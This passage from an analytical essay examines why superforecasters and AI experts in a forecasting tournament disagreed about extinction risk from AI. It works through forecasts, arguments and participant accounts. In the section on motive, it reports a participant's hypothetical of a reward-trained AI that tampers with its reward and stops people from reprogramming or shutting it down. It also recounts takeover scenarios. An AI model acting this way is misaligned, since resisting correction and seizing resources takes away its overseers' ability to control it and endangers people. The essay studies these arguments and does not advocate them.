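Karger followed the discussions as they happened and remembers two kinds of exchange. In some, an expert would cite the estimates in Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would stall. In others, someone would point out a fact that another participant had overlooked, and that participant would agree and revise their forecast. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that participants were willing to learn from each other when the dispute was about a fact. Disputes about whose judgment to trust were harder to settle, and there were few facts that could resolve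 the one about extinction from AI.

Karger had hoped for more agreement. His main conclusion was that strongly held beliefs are very hard to change, and that the arguments for high or low risk do not persuade people who already disagree.

### What forecasters said after GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after forecasting closed, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Anyone who had dismissed AI risk because the technology seemed overhyped now had a reason to think again. In May 2023 FRI went back to a few XPT forecasters to see whether they wanted to change their estimates, and according to *The Extinction Tournament* they mostly did not. (This was a separate exercise from the study in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which also dates from that spring.)

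Forecasters elsewhere did respond to events. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% to 38%. The same essay calculates that if the XPT superforecasters had raised their estimates in proportion, they would have reached about 5% for AI and 11% for all causes, still well below the XPT's experts.

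Forecasters who kept their estimates were not necessarily being stubborn. As the essay points out, the main lesson of those months was that powerful AI might arrive sooner, and most XPT participants already expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, before 2100. A superforecaster who moves their AGI forecast from 2060 to 2040 has learned little about whether AGI will kill everyone by 2100. Even when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was only 1%.

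The essay's author acknowledges a gap in the argument, since AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to make it safe, which should raise the risk somewhat. But the author doubts that people who put extinction at 0.4% were thinking along those lines. The check involved only a few people, so it is weak evidence of how the other participants would have answered. It does suggest that a lack of new evidence about what AI could do was not why the debate failed to persuade those few.

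### Worry about one danger went with worry about the others

Participants who gave AI a higher chance of causing disaster also tended to give higher chances to nuclear war and biological threats. FRI's announcement describes the estimates as highly correlated across topics. It also reports that the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk.

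Karger suggests the correlation may mean that people disagree about how fragile the world is, and not just about AI. Someone who trusts governments and companies to notice trouble and respond in time would give low estimates for all three dangers, while someone who expects institutions to fail under pressure would give high ones. If that is what separated the two sides, months of argument about AI in particular would not have addressed the underlying disagreement.

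The correlation could also arise because people use numbers differently. One person may write 1% for something very unlikely, while another writes 0.001%. The near-agreement on natural causes is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because experts who habitually wrote larger numbers should have given a larger one there too. But people can set that habit aside when they know how often something happens, as with the asteroids.

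Pooling the two groups would also create a correlation. Suppose every expert gave 3% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war, while every superforecaster gave 0.38% and 0.07%. The two answers would be perfectly correlated across the tournament, even though everyone within each group gave the same answers. The correlation is better evidence of a shared outlook if it also holds within each group.

### Both groups gave AI the most extra money

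In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide resources among the different dangers. Separate questions covered an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers with general skills, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

The two groups each answered three questions in two surveys, giving 12 sets of answers. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share in 11 of them. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. They had put AI first before the tournament, so their priorities shifted slightly away from AI over the same months that their estimate of extinction risk from AI fell.

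Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded. An extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers should go where current efforts fall furthest short, whereas the $50 billion question had participants assume no current spending and divide the total among the risks. Both groups gave AI a smaller share of the $50 billion than of the extra money or researchers, which fits her explanation.

The superforecasters' own forecasts also go some way towards explaining why they ranked AI so high while thinking a nuclear catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe kills at least 800 million people and extinction kills nearly all eight billion. On their medians for 2100, the expected number of deaths is then at least 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear war:

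AI: (2.13% − 0.38%) × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 44 million

Nuclear war: (4% − 0.074%) × 800 million + 0.074% × 8 billion ≈ 37 million

These are rough lower limits, because a catastrophe short of extinction could kill far more than 10% of humanity. But they show that a person can reasonably give more money to reducing the risk from AI even if they think AI is the less likely cause of catastrophe.

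Karger wonders whether the groups would agree more about what to do than about how large the risks are, and imagines both supporting legal liability for AI developers, for example. The allocation answers give this idea only limited support, because each question fixed the total in advance. Someone who thought all the dangers were tiny could divide the money the same way as someone who thought they were all large, as long as they ranked the dangers alike. But how much society should spend on AI risk overall, or how much economic benefit it should give up to reduce that risk, depends on how large the risk is.

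## What the two groups argued about AI

Hadshar finds six disputes about AI in the teams' rationales: whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it could kill nearly everyone, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would arrive suddenly, whether it would pursue the wrong goals, and whether people would give it control of anything dangerous. One team called its members with lower risk estimates "optimists" and those with higher estimates "pessimists", terms that suit the whole debate.

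Experts and superforecasters wrote these summaries together, so readers can rarely tell which group made a given argument. They can learn from the arguments what people disagreed about, but need the forecasts to see how far the two groups differed.

### Whether advanced AI would arrive in time

Participants who expected advanced AI soon pointed to recent models such as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. Some accepted the "scaling hypothesis", which holds that developers can reach AGI with bigger models and more computing power, without a theoretical breakthrough.

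Other participants expected the gains from scaling to level off. One team noted that earlier AI methods had also improved quickly and then stalled, and that nobody on the steep part of an S-shaped curve can tell where it will flatten. Some expected a shortage of training data, because most human behavior has never been digitized. Others thought the cost of scaling would soon exceed the budgets of even the biggest companies. One participant suggested that we might live in a simulation whose operators would block AGI.

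The teams also disagreed about generality. Several participants thought AI systems did well at single tasks but that combining many skills in one system would be much harder. Another team replied that Gato, a system from the AI company DeepMind, already handled diverse tasks. However, a system can attempt many tasks without being good at all of them.

The two groups also argued over past predictions about AI. Optimists cited failed forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, while pessimists replied that recent progress had often come faster than experts predicted. One team attributed its members' disagreement to how far back they looked. Some projected from the past year or two, and others from about 75 years in which people had repeatedly expected too much of AI.

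Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes two ways FRI asked about timing. Participants predicted when an AI system would first pass four tests: holding a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answering questions from many fields, solving programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. They also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed.

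| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| One system passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine gave a date, compared with roughly 30 superforecasters for each. Still, most people in both groups expected AGI this century. The AI experts' estimate was 1.2 times the superforecasters' for AGI by 2100 and about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction from AI.

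The groups were even closer on what AI would be able to do by 2030. The XPT's full report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, found little or no difference between their forecasts for three benchmarks, including one for mathematics. It concluded that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period when progress slows. The newsletter's author, Scott Alexander, infers that much of the disagreement was about whether high scores indicated general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks.

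Discussion brought the superforecasters' views closer together, but not the AI experts'. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the four tests shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread of the experts' dates grew by 35%. There were nine experts, so one or two large revisions could account for the increase.

A survey after the tournament casts some doubt on how settled these views were. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and the AI experts 20%, far less than their earlier dates would suggest. They may have thought that a machine could pass the four tests without being able to do everyone's job. But some answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year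 was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the AI experts' median fell from 15% to 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some people must have contradicted themselves.

### Whether AI could kill nearly everyone, and why it would

The optimists' most detailed argument was about the last few thousand survivors. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes, so reducing the human population below 5,000 would be extremely hard. Another team said that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons, because neither would threaten it.

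Pessimists listed ways AI might kill huge numbers of people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and self-replicating nanobots. One team objected that designing a new pathogen takes laboratory experiments as well as intelligence, and that someone would have to make and spread it. Others expected the world's armies to fight back while the AI was still trying to take over mines and chip factories. Pessimists answered that AGI might invent technologies nobody had thought of, which left the optimists nothing specific to dispute.

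Two of the pessimists' scenarios addressed the point about remote villages because they did not require the AI to hunt anyone down. The AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

The argument about remote survivors explains little of the gap between the groups. It applies to extinction but hardly to catastrophe, and the AI experts' final estimate of catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction was 18% of their estimate of catastrophe, while the experts' was 25% of theirs. That difference accounts for a factor of only 1.4 in the eightfold gap on extinction.

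The teams also debated motive. Some optimists said that AI would have no ill will towards people and might prefer to control them as a resource. One team's AI expert argued that an AI system could act against people without ill will. Developers train some systems by giving them a numerical reward for good results, and a capable system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system could foresee this and would have to stop them to protect its reward.

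This answers the point about ill will but not the one about raccoons, since villagers in Papua New Guinea cannot shut down a data center. The same team argued that the villagers would die too, because a system maximizing its reward would need ever more computing power and would eventually convert all available matter into computers. Another team asked why such a system would confine itself to Earth when space holds far more resources. Pessimists could reply that Earth is closest, but Hadshar records no such reply.

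### Whether it would arrive suddenly, misaligned and with people's help

Hadshar lists only the pessimists' arguments about whether AGI could arrive suddenly. One was that an AI about as capable as its designers could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same. One forecaster guessed that this loop would start after computing power had grown by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or algorithms had improved by an equivalent amount. Another team feared that a company might unexpectedly get AGI just by making a model four times bigger.

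Optimists could have replied that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, but they did not. The omission matters because the speed of change affects the other disputes. If AI improves over decades, people have time to notice and correct mistakes, but several pessimists feared that fast progress would leave only a few attempts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, wrote afterwards that he would have preferred to concentrate on questions like this one. According to his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, the organizers asked participants to cover at least 15 questions each.

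An AI is "misaligned" if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Optimists expected the growing field of AI safety to find ways to prevent this, and some thought AI systems could keep each other in check. Pessimists replied that safety research was falling behind. One team cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point.

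The teams argued most directly about whether people would hand over control to AI. Some optimists said a human would always stay in the loop, especially with nuclear weapons. Pessimists on the same team replied that armies want faster decisions when they suspect a nuclear attack, and might wrongly trust AI to make fewer mistakes. Another team saw no advantage in the extra speed, because nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays. One team's optimists expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous, while its pessimists doubted that regulation was possible.

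### How much of the gap remains if AGI arrives

If the groups had differed mainly about timing, their estimates of extinction should have come together once they assumed the same arrival date. FRI tested this in the survey after the tournament by asking participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. It also asked them to suppose "transformative AI", which it defined as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year. Hadshar gives these medians:

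| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row differs from the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because it covers only people who also answered the survey.

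Assuming AGI by 2070 widens the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, but lowers the ratio between them from 8.9 to 6. On a logarithmic scale, which measures differences as ratios, about four-fifths of the gap remains (log 6 / log 8.9 ≈ 0.82).

Swapping the two groups' views is another way to separate timing from danger, if each median is treated as one person's belief. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and put the risk at 1% if it arrived by then, which accounts for 13% × 1% = 0.13 percentage points of their overall 0.225% risk. The remaining 0.095 points imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI has not arrived by 2070. The same calculation for the AI experts gives a risk of 6% with AGI by 2070 and 1% without it.

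Superforecasters who adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI, but kept their own view of the danger, would arrive at

20% × 1% + 80% × 0.11% ≈ 0.29%

If they kept their own 13% and adopted the experts' view of the danger, they would arrive at

13% × 6% + 87% × 1% ≈ 1.65%

The second figure closes most of the gap with the experts' 2%. On these numbers, the groups disagreed mainly about what AGI would do and only slightly about when it would arrive.

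The comparison is imperfect because the questions were worded differently. In the tournament, FRI defined extinction and asked about AI as its cause. The survey asked only for "the probability of human extinction", with no definition, so anyone who took it literally would have included nuclear war and every other cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as the survey's figures for a world with AGI. This may be a coincidence, but the increases from 0.225% and 2% could partly reflect the change of wording. The samples were also small, with 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts.

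When the horizon was extended by a century to 2200, the superforecasters tripled their estimate, while the experts raised theirs by only one point. Subject to the reservations above, this suggests that part of the disagreement may have been about how quickly disaster would follow AGI. The rationales contain little about why it might be slow.

The smaller gap under transformative AI is harder to interpret. It comes entirely from the experts, who gave 3%, compared with 6% for AGI. Perhaps they assumed that people would still control a booming economy.

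### Scott Alexander's breakdown

Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wanted to find where he disagreed with the superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten, he divides the path to extinction into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, it is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. The XPT has data only on the first step. For the other two, he uses Metaculus, but admits he has to "fudge a lot of things" because its questions were not written for this purpose.

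Alexander reads the XPT answers as roughly an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. He guesses that the forecasters would have given AGI a 50% chance of leading to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which makes the overall chance of superintelligence 40%. He thinks this is low enough to explain why XPT forecasters feared an AI catastrophe less than Metaculus users did, even if they were no more hopeful about alignment. It does not explain their low estimates of extinction risk, so he infers that they thought AI more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone.

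The 50% has no basis in XPT data, because FRI didn't ask about superintelligence. Alexander was also comparing XPT forecasters with Metaculus users, not superforecasters with experts. His missing step could still explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, but only with more extreme numbers. Their different forecasts of AGI by 2100 account for a factor of 1.2 in the 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe, which leaves a factor of 4.8. If the two groups agreed completely about what superintelligence would do, the missing step would have to account for all of that remainder. Even if the experts were certain that AGI would lead to superintelligence, the superforecasters would have had to put the chance at only 21%.

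McCluskey's impression gives the idea some support. He wrote that the debate left large disagreements about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and he guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become.

### Arguments that met and arguments that did not

The two groups directly disagreed about scaling, safety research, military control and regulation, so participants could at least look for evidence on the same claims. But persuading someone on one of these points might have changed their estimate very little. Suppose two people each estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of six steps leading to it. One gives every step 56% and gets 3%, while the other gives every step 40% and gets 0.4%. If the second person accepts 56% for one step, their estimate rises only to about 0.6%. Nobody knows whether participants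 reasoned this way, because the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask them for a probability at each step. But its 2023 follow-up found that resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would probably close only about 5% of the gap on AI risk.

The pessimists mostly told a causal story, in which one development leads to the next. Forecasters who argued from past hype rarely addressed that story. They relied on a base rate, meaning how often similar predictions had come true, which they could cite without finding a flaw in any particular step. Adding detail to the story did not change the record of failed predictions. To settle the matter, the two sides would first have had to agree on whether AI in 2022 belonged in the same category as the earlier disappointments.

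In McCluskey's account, written from the pessimists' side, many superforecasters suspected that the latest advances were just more hype, and some recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted. He thought the industry had gone from overstating its progress to understating it, but he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why. He had the impression that the most general AI had overtaken about 10% of human cognition, up from less than 1% a decade earlier, but he could not support this with solid evidence.

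McCluskey had more success when the doubt was specific. One participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar doubts that they never got around to discussing.

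A participant on the other side made a similar complaint in a comment on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with substantial criticism of their position. He thought the tournament and its online platform worked well enough for disagreements of degree but were poorly suited to the more fundamental disagreements about AI.

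## Who took part and how much they engaged

Soon after FRI published its full report on the XPT in July 2023, readers proposed two explanations for the deadlock that did not depend on the arguments about AI. Some thought the organizers had brought together people who were bound to disagree. Others, including several participants, thought the debate had been too shallow and tiring to change anyone's mind.

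### How the organizers found their experts

The organizers wrote to organizations that work on existential risk, university departments, and university and company research laboratories. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organizers asked professional contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The organizers then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.

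The organizers chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change, and 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity. AI had the most because the organizers wanted the number of experts in each subject to roughly match the number of questions they would ask about it. The experts' experience varied widely. According to FRI's report, they included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks. Karger thinks the group was younger than most people would expect.

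Karger calls the group a convenience sample, meaning its members were easy to reach and willing to take part. It doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe. He would have preferred to start with perhaps 2,000 people chosen by a clear rule, invite a sample of them, and report how those who accepted compared with the larger group.

Critics focused on two results from a survey of the participants. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and they often rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. Forty-four percent of the experts also said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

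More than half of the experts spent less than 200 hours a year on the subject, or about four hours a week. An AI researcher can know a great deal about AI but have thought very little about whether it will cause human extinction.

### What the choice of participants can explain

People who go to effective altruism meetups may have accepted the case for AI risk years before the XPT, and those who found it silly may have stopped going. If meetup attendees made up 42% of the AI experts, they could have raised the group's median forecast substantially.

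About 42% of experts of all kinds had been to a meetup. If the share was the same among the 29 AI experts who gave forecasts for extinction by 2100, about 12 of them had been to one. Their median of 3% means that at least 15 of the 29 gave 3% or more. If all 12 meetup-goers did so, only three of the other 17 had to, and most AI experts outside the movement could have agreed with the superforecasters. This is the most favorable case for the objection that ties to the movement explain the gap, and the share of meetup-goers among AI experts may have been different. A direct test would compare the first forecasts of experts who had been to a meetup with those of experts who had not. If the forecasts were similar, ties to the movement would not explain the gap.

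Some evidence from outside the XPT suggests that recruitment only partly explains how worried its AI experts were. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to thousands of researchers who had published machine learning papers. Roughly 40% of those who replied put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. In the XPT, half of the AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% or more. The two questions define a catastrophe differently, but the researchers AI Impacts found through their papers seem to have been about as worried as the experts FRI found partly through existential-risk organizations. The AI Impacts sample is also biased if worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about AI risk.

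A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cites the nuclear forecasts as another difficulty for the idea that the experts merely brought the effective altruism movement's opinions with them. Effective altruists tend to think extinction from nuclear war is very unlikely, and Ord put the existential risk from it at 0.1% over the coming century. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, which is higher than that idea would suggest. But there were only 12 nuclear experts, and they may have had fewer ties to the movement than the AI experts did.

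A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected, half in jest, that people who make a living working on a danger will say it is large, either because that belief drew them into the field or because they need the field to continue. If so, specialists should rate the danger they work on higher than the XPT's other experts do. One biology expert's account fits this. The biologist gave biological catastrophes a higher chance than the superforecasters did, because synthetic biology had opened up new ways of killing people, but had little to contribute on AI and went along with everyone else's predictions. Specialists would also give higher ratings if they knew of real dangers that others had missed.

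Some participants also questioned how the superforecasters were selected. One wrote on the same page that the organizers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster, although he was not one. Another had the impression that the selection had not been very strict. A third had found the tournament through the newsletter, had no relevant qualifications, and wondered whether he had got in by accident. If many of the superforecasters had been ordinary volunteers, they should have done worse than the experts on questions with early answers. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 such questions and found that the two groups did about equally well, which suggests that neither was much weaker than the other at short-range forecasting but does not show that either was good at it.

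These objections all concern the opinions people arrived with. The groups were already far apart on AI in the private first stage, and different participants might have produced a smaller gap. But the participants then had months of access to each other's arguments. An expert who believed in AI risk mainly because his friends did should have had a lot to learn from a skeptic outside his social circle.

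Selection can explain why the groups stayed apart only with an added assumption, such as that the organizers happened to choose people who had already made up their minds. An FRI employee, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that most of the experts had considered views on these topics before they came. Such people have usually met the standard objections and found answers to them. This is a reasonable explanation for the experts but not for the superforecasters, most of whom had spent little time on existential risk. The superforecasters had the most to learn, and their median probability of extinction from AI fell slightly.

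### Were the experts unusually open-minded?

Another comment on the announcement attributes the difference to personality. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, so joining the XPT was normal for them. Spending months debating existential risks online was a much more unusual choice for a researcher with a demanding job. The commenter inferred that the experts who joined were high in openness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, and that open people more readily accept unorthodox ideas such as extinction from AI. As evidence, the commenter cited the dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, which may mean that many experts had second thoughts about joining.

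Karger's explanation for the same figures is that experts are busy. If, as the commenter's theory implies, the less open experts left and openness goes with worry, the experts who remained should have been more worried than the group that started. Instead, the AI experts' median estimate fell from 6% to 3%. Something else could have lowered the median by more than the departures raised it, but the figures don't support the theory.

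The nuclear forecasts also suggest that openness to strange ideas wasn't the main difference between the groups. The nuclear experts' estimate of extinction from nuclear war was about 7.4 times the superforecasters', nearly as large a ratio as the 7.9 for AI. If openness were the main difference, the nuclear ratio should have been much smaller, because governments and newspapers have worried about nuclear war since the 1940s and fearing it doesn't take an unusual personality.

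The commenter also suggested that neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, might lead people to a general belief that the world is dangerous. This explanation fits the nuclear forecasts better. It would also help explain why people who disagreed about extinction expected much the same developments over the next few years.

The commenter proposed two ways to test this. FRI could give every participant a personality questionnaire. It could also recruit a third group, made up of academics at American universities who work on unrelated subjects and would have to commit as much time as the experts did. A quick poll of the public would not work, since answering a poll takes no commitment. If the academics' estimates were close to the experts', that would suggest that the kind of person who joins such a tournament tends to give high estimates. If they were closer to the superforecasters', the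 experts' higher numbers would more likely come from what they knew or already believed about the dangers. Until someone runs a test like this, the personality theory is a guess. It also explains the failure to persuade no better than the other versions of the selection objection, because people who are open to unusual ideas ought to be open to giving them up.

### Familiarity with AI safety and worry about it

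In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers a different reason why the superforecasters did not change their minds. He thinks many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and perhaps some of the AI experts had not either, if they build robot arms. He doubts that even a clever person could absorb the subject in two months while also discussing a dozen other questions. A reader replied that the arguments are not that hard to understand, and that the participants surely knew the idea from Bostrom, or at least from the *Terminator* films, and found it implausible.

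Field's survey, which has no connection with the XPT, is relevant to this dispute. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as not being switched off. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks from AI overstated. Similarly,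 among those who knew at least fairly well what "scalable oversight" was (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the reverse. And about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the ideas and took the risks seriously, so even this small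 group could have produced part of the correlation.

Field also acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. This could distort both the overall level of concern and the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar respondents, though it matters less for the comparison.

The survey included an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The reading took less than five minutes. Only 87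 people reached this last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.

The XPT's superforecasters had much more exposure than that. They spent weeks on teams with experts and could read what the experts wrote. If ignorance of the arguments had been keeping their estimates low, their median should have risen as they learned. It fell instead, which counts against the simplest version of Alexander's explanation. His explanation could still be right if the people who knew the arguments were absent or explained them badly.

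In an account that Alexander quotes, McCluskey said he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with and noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. He described the experts as more competent than media pundits or politicians, though perhaps not by much. The skeptical participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten sympathized with the other side but similarly complained that most of the worried people had only a surface knowledge of machine learning. Among Field's respondents, too, the most concerned were slightly less familiar with technical ideas from machine learning.

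McCluskey's observation and FRI's claim to have recruited well-published AI researchers could both be true. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and another participant remembered teammates as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. An accomplished researcher who wrote little would have been easy to overlook, and would have done little to inform the rest of the team.

### How much the departures matter

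The organizers asked busy people for several months of work, and many dropped out. If the dropout rates apply to the 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the sample, about 41 experts and 17 superforecasters left before the end. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. If staying would have changed the minds of those who left, the XPT results understate how much debate can persuade people.

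FRI selected 32 AI experts, and its final medians for AI risk use forecasts from 29 or 30, even though half of all experts left. The AI experts may have left much less often than the others, FRI may have kept the last forecasts of people who left, or the count of 80 experts may include only those who stayed. Keeping the forecasts of people who left could hide the effect of debate, as an invented and extreme example shows. If 15 of 30 experts left after each giving 6%, and the 15 who stayed were completely persuaded and went down to 0.38%, the median of everyone's last forecasts would be about 3.2%, halfway between the two numbers. Readers would see a large remaining gap and conclude that debate had failed, although it had persuaded everyone who stayed.

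Karger reports that the people who stayed in the XPT did not change their minds much, so he thinks the final forecasts are close to what FRI would have obtained if nobody had left. He adds that the people who left probably would not have changed their minds either. That second claim is harder to accept, since the only evidence about them is their early forecasts and the fact that they left.

### What participants remembered

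About a dozen participants have described the tournament in blog posts and online comments. These participants were self-selected, most wrote on sites popular with people who already follow the debate about AI risk, and each had seen only one or two teams, so their accounts are useful evidence of what could go wrong but not of how often it did.

Their most common complaint was that there was too much to do. McCluskey thought the organizers had spread the attempt at persuasion too thinly over the 59 questions, and the biologist agreed. The minimum commitment in the recruitment notice came to between 36 and 48 hours. McCluskey says the organizers assigned each person 15 or more questions, which would leave at most about three hours per question for research, writing, reading and debate in all four stages. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, found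 a note saying that a single first forecast, on pandemics, had taken about 90 minutes.

The same participant described losing motivation. Teammates often took more than a week to respond to a comment, and by then the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on old notes. Other people's notes looked hasty and were hard to read. The participant thought that teams of three to five would have felt more sociable, and that experts should have kept to the questions they knew about. Another participant said the tournament had felt like a drag at times, but that they finished because they had promised to, believed in the value of forecasting, and wanted the money.

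Some of the fatigue had set in before the two sides met. One participant recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts were on the same teams, everyone had been working for months, and the organizers no longer required a minimum of forum activity as they had in the earlier team stage. McCluskey thought the discussions had achieved most of what they would within a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. If both were right, people had the least energy for the part of the tournament that mattered most to its main aim. But the first participant later played down fatigue and said other causes were stronger. In this participant's view, experts were inclined to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them. The participant also wondered whether each side's identity as a team had made people stubborn.

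Others blamed the medium. One participant wrote that they had had many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their views, but perhaps never in an online comment thread. This participant had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament to find the assumptions behind each disagreement, but recognized that calls would be hard to arrange and would make the debate harder for researchers to analyze. Karger sees merit in this criticism. The organizers did not put people in a room or on a video call for a fixed number of hours, and they assigned nobody to notice when two participants were stuck and help them find out why.

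The biologist failed to convince the superforecasters partly because the tournament's rules on information hazards limited what participants could write about how to cause a biological disaster. The argument that a new kind of weapon is possible is much harder to make convincingly without describing the weapon. These limits could be a good explanation for stubborn disagreement about pathogens, but they are a poor one for AI, because the teams' rationales contain plenty of scenarios for how AI might kill people, and the skeptics read them and were not persuaded.

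The harshest accounts came from comments on Astral Codex Ten. The man who doubted that he was a superforecaster said that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion, and he rated the discussion barely above the normal level of the internet. One member of the group believed that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. The unqualified recruit answered all the first-stage questions with some care, but asked to withdraw after finding that nobody on his team, himself included, was building a discussion. He had grown tired of rewording the same general skepticism for each question, and felt that asking about extinction in so many ways pushed people towards taking it seriously.

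Another commenter remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Such answers have a limited effect on a median, because an absurd number counts no more than any other number on the same side of the middle. They are better evidence about the quality of the discussion, where a careless participant takes a place that someone with an argument could have filled.

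Not everyone agreed that the debates were poor. One participant told the recruit he was sorry the recruit had left early, because most of the best discussions had come in the later stages. That is the opposite of what the fatigue theory would suggest, at least for that participant's team. Karger, who could read every team's exchanges, thought some were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. He could not say what share of the exchanges were good or bad, but he saw serious engagement from both superforecasters and experts.

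### What low effort would predict

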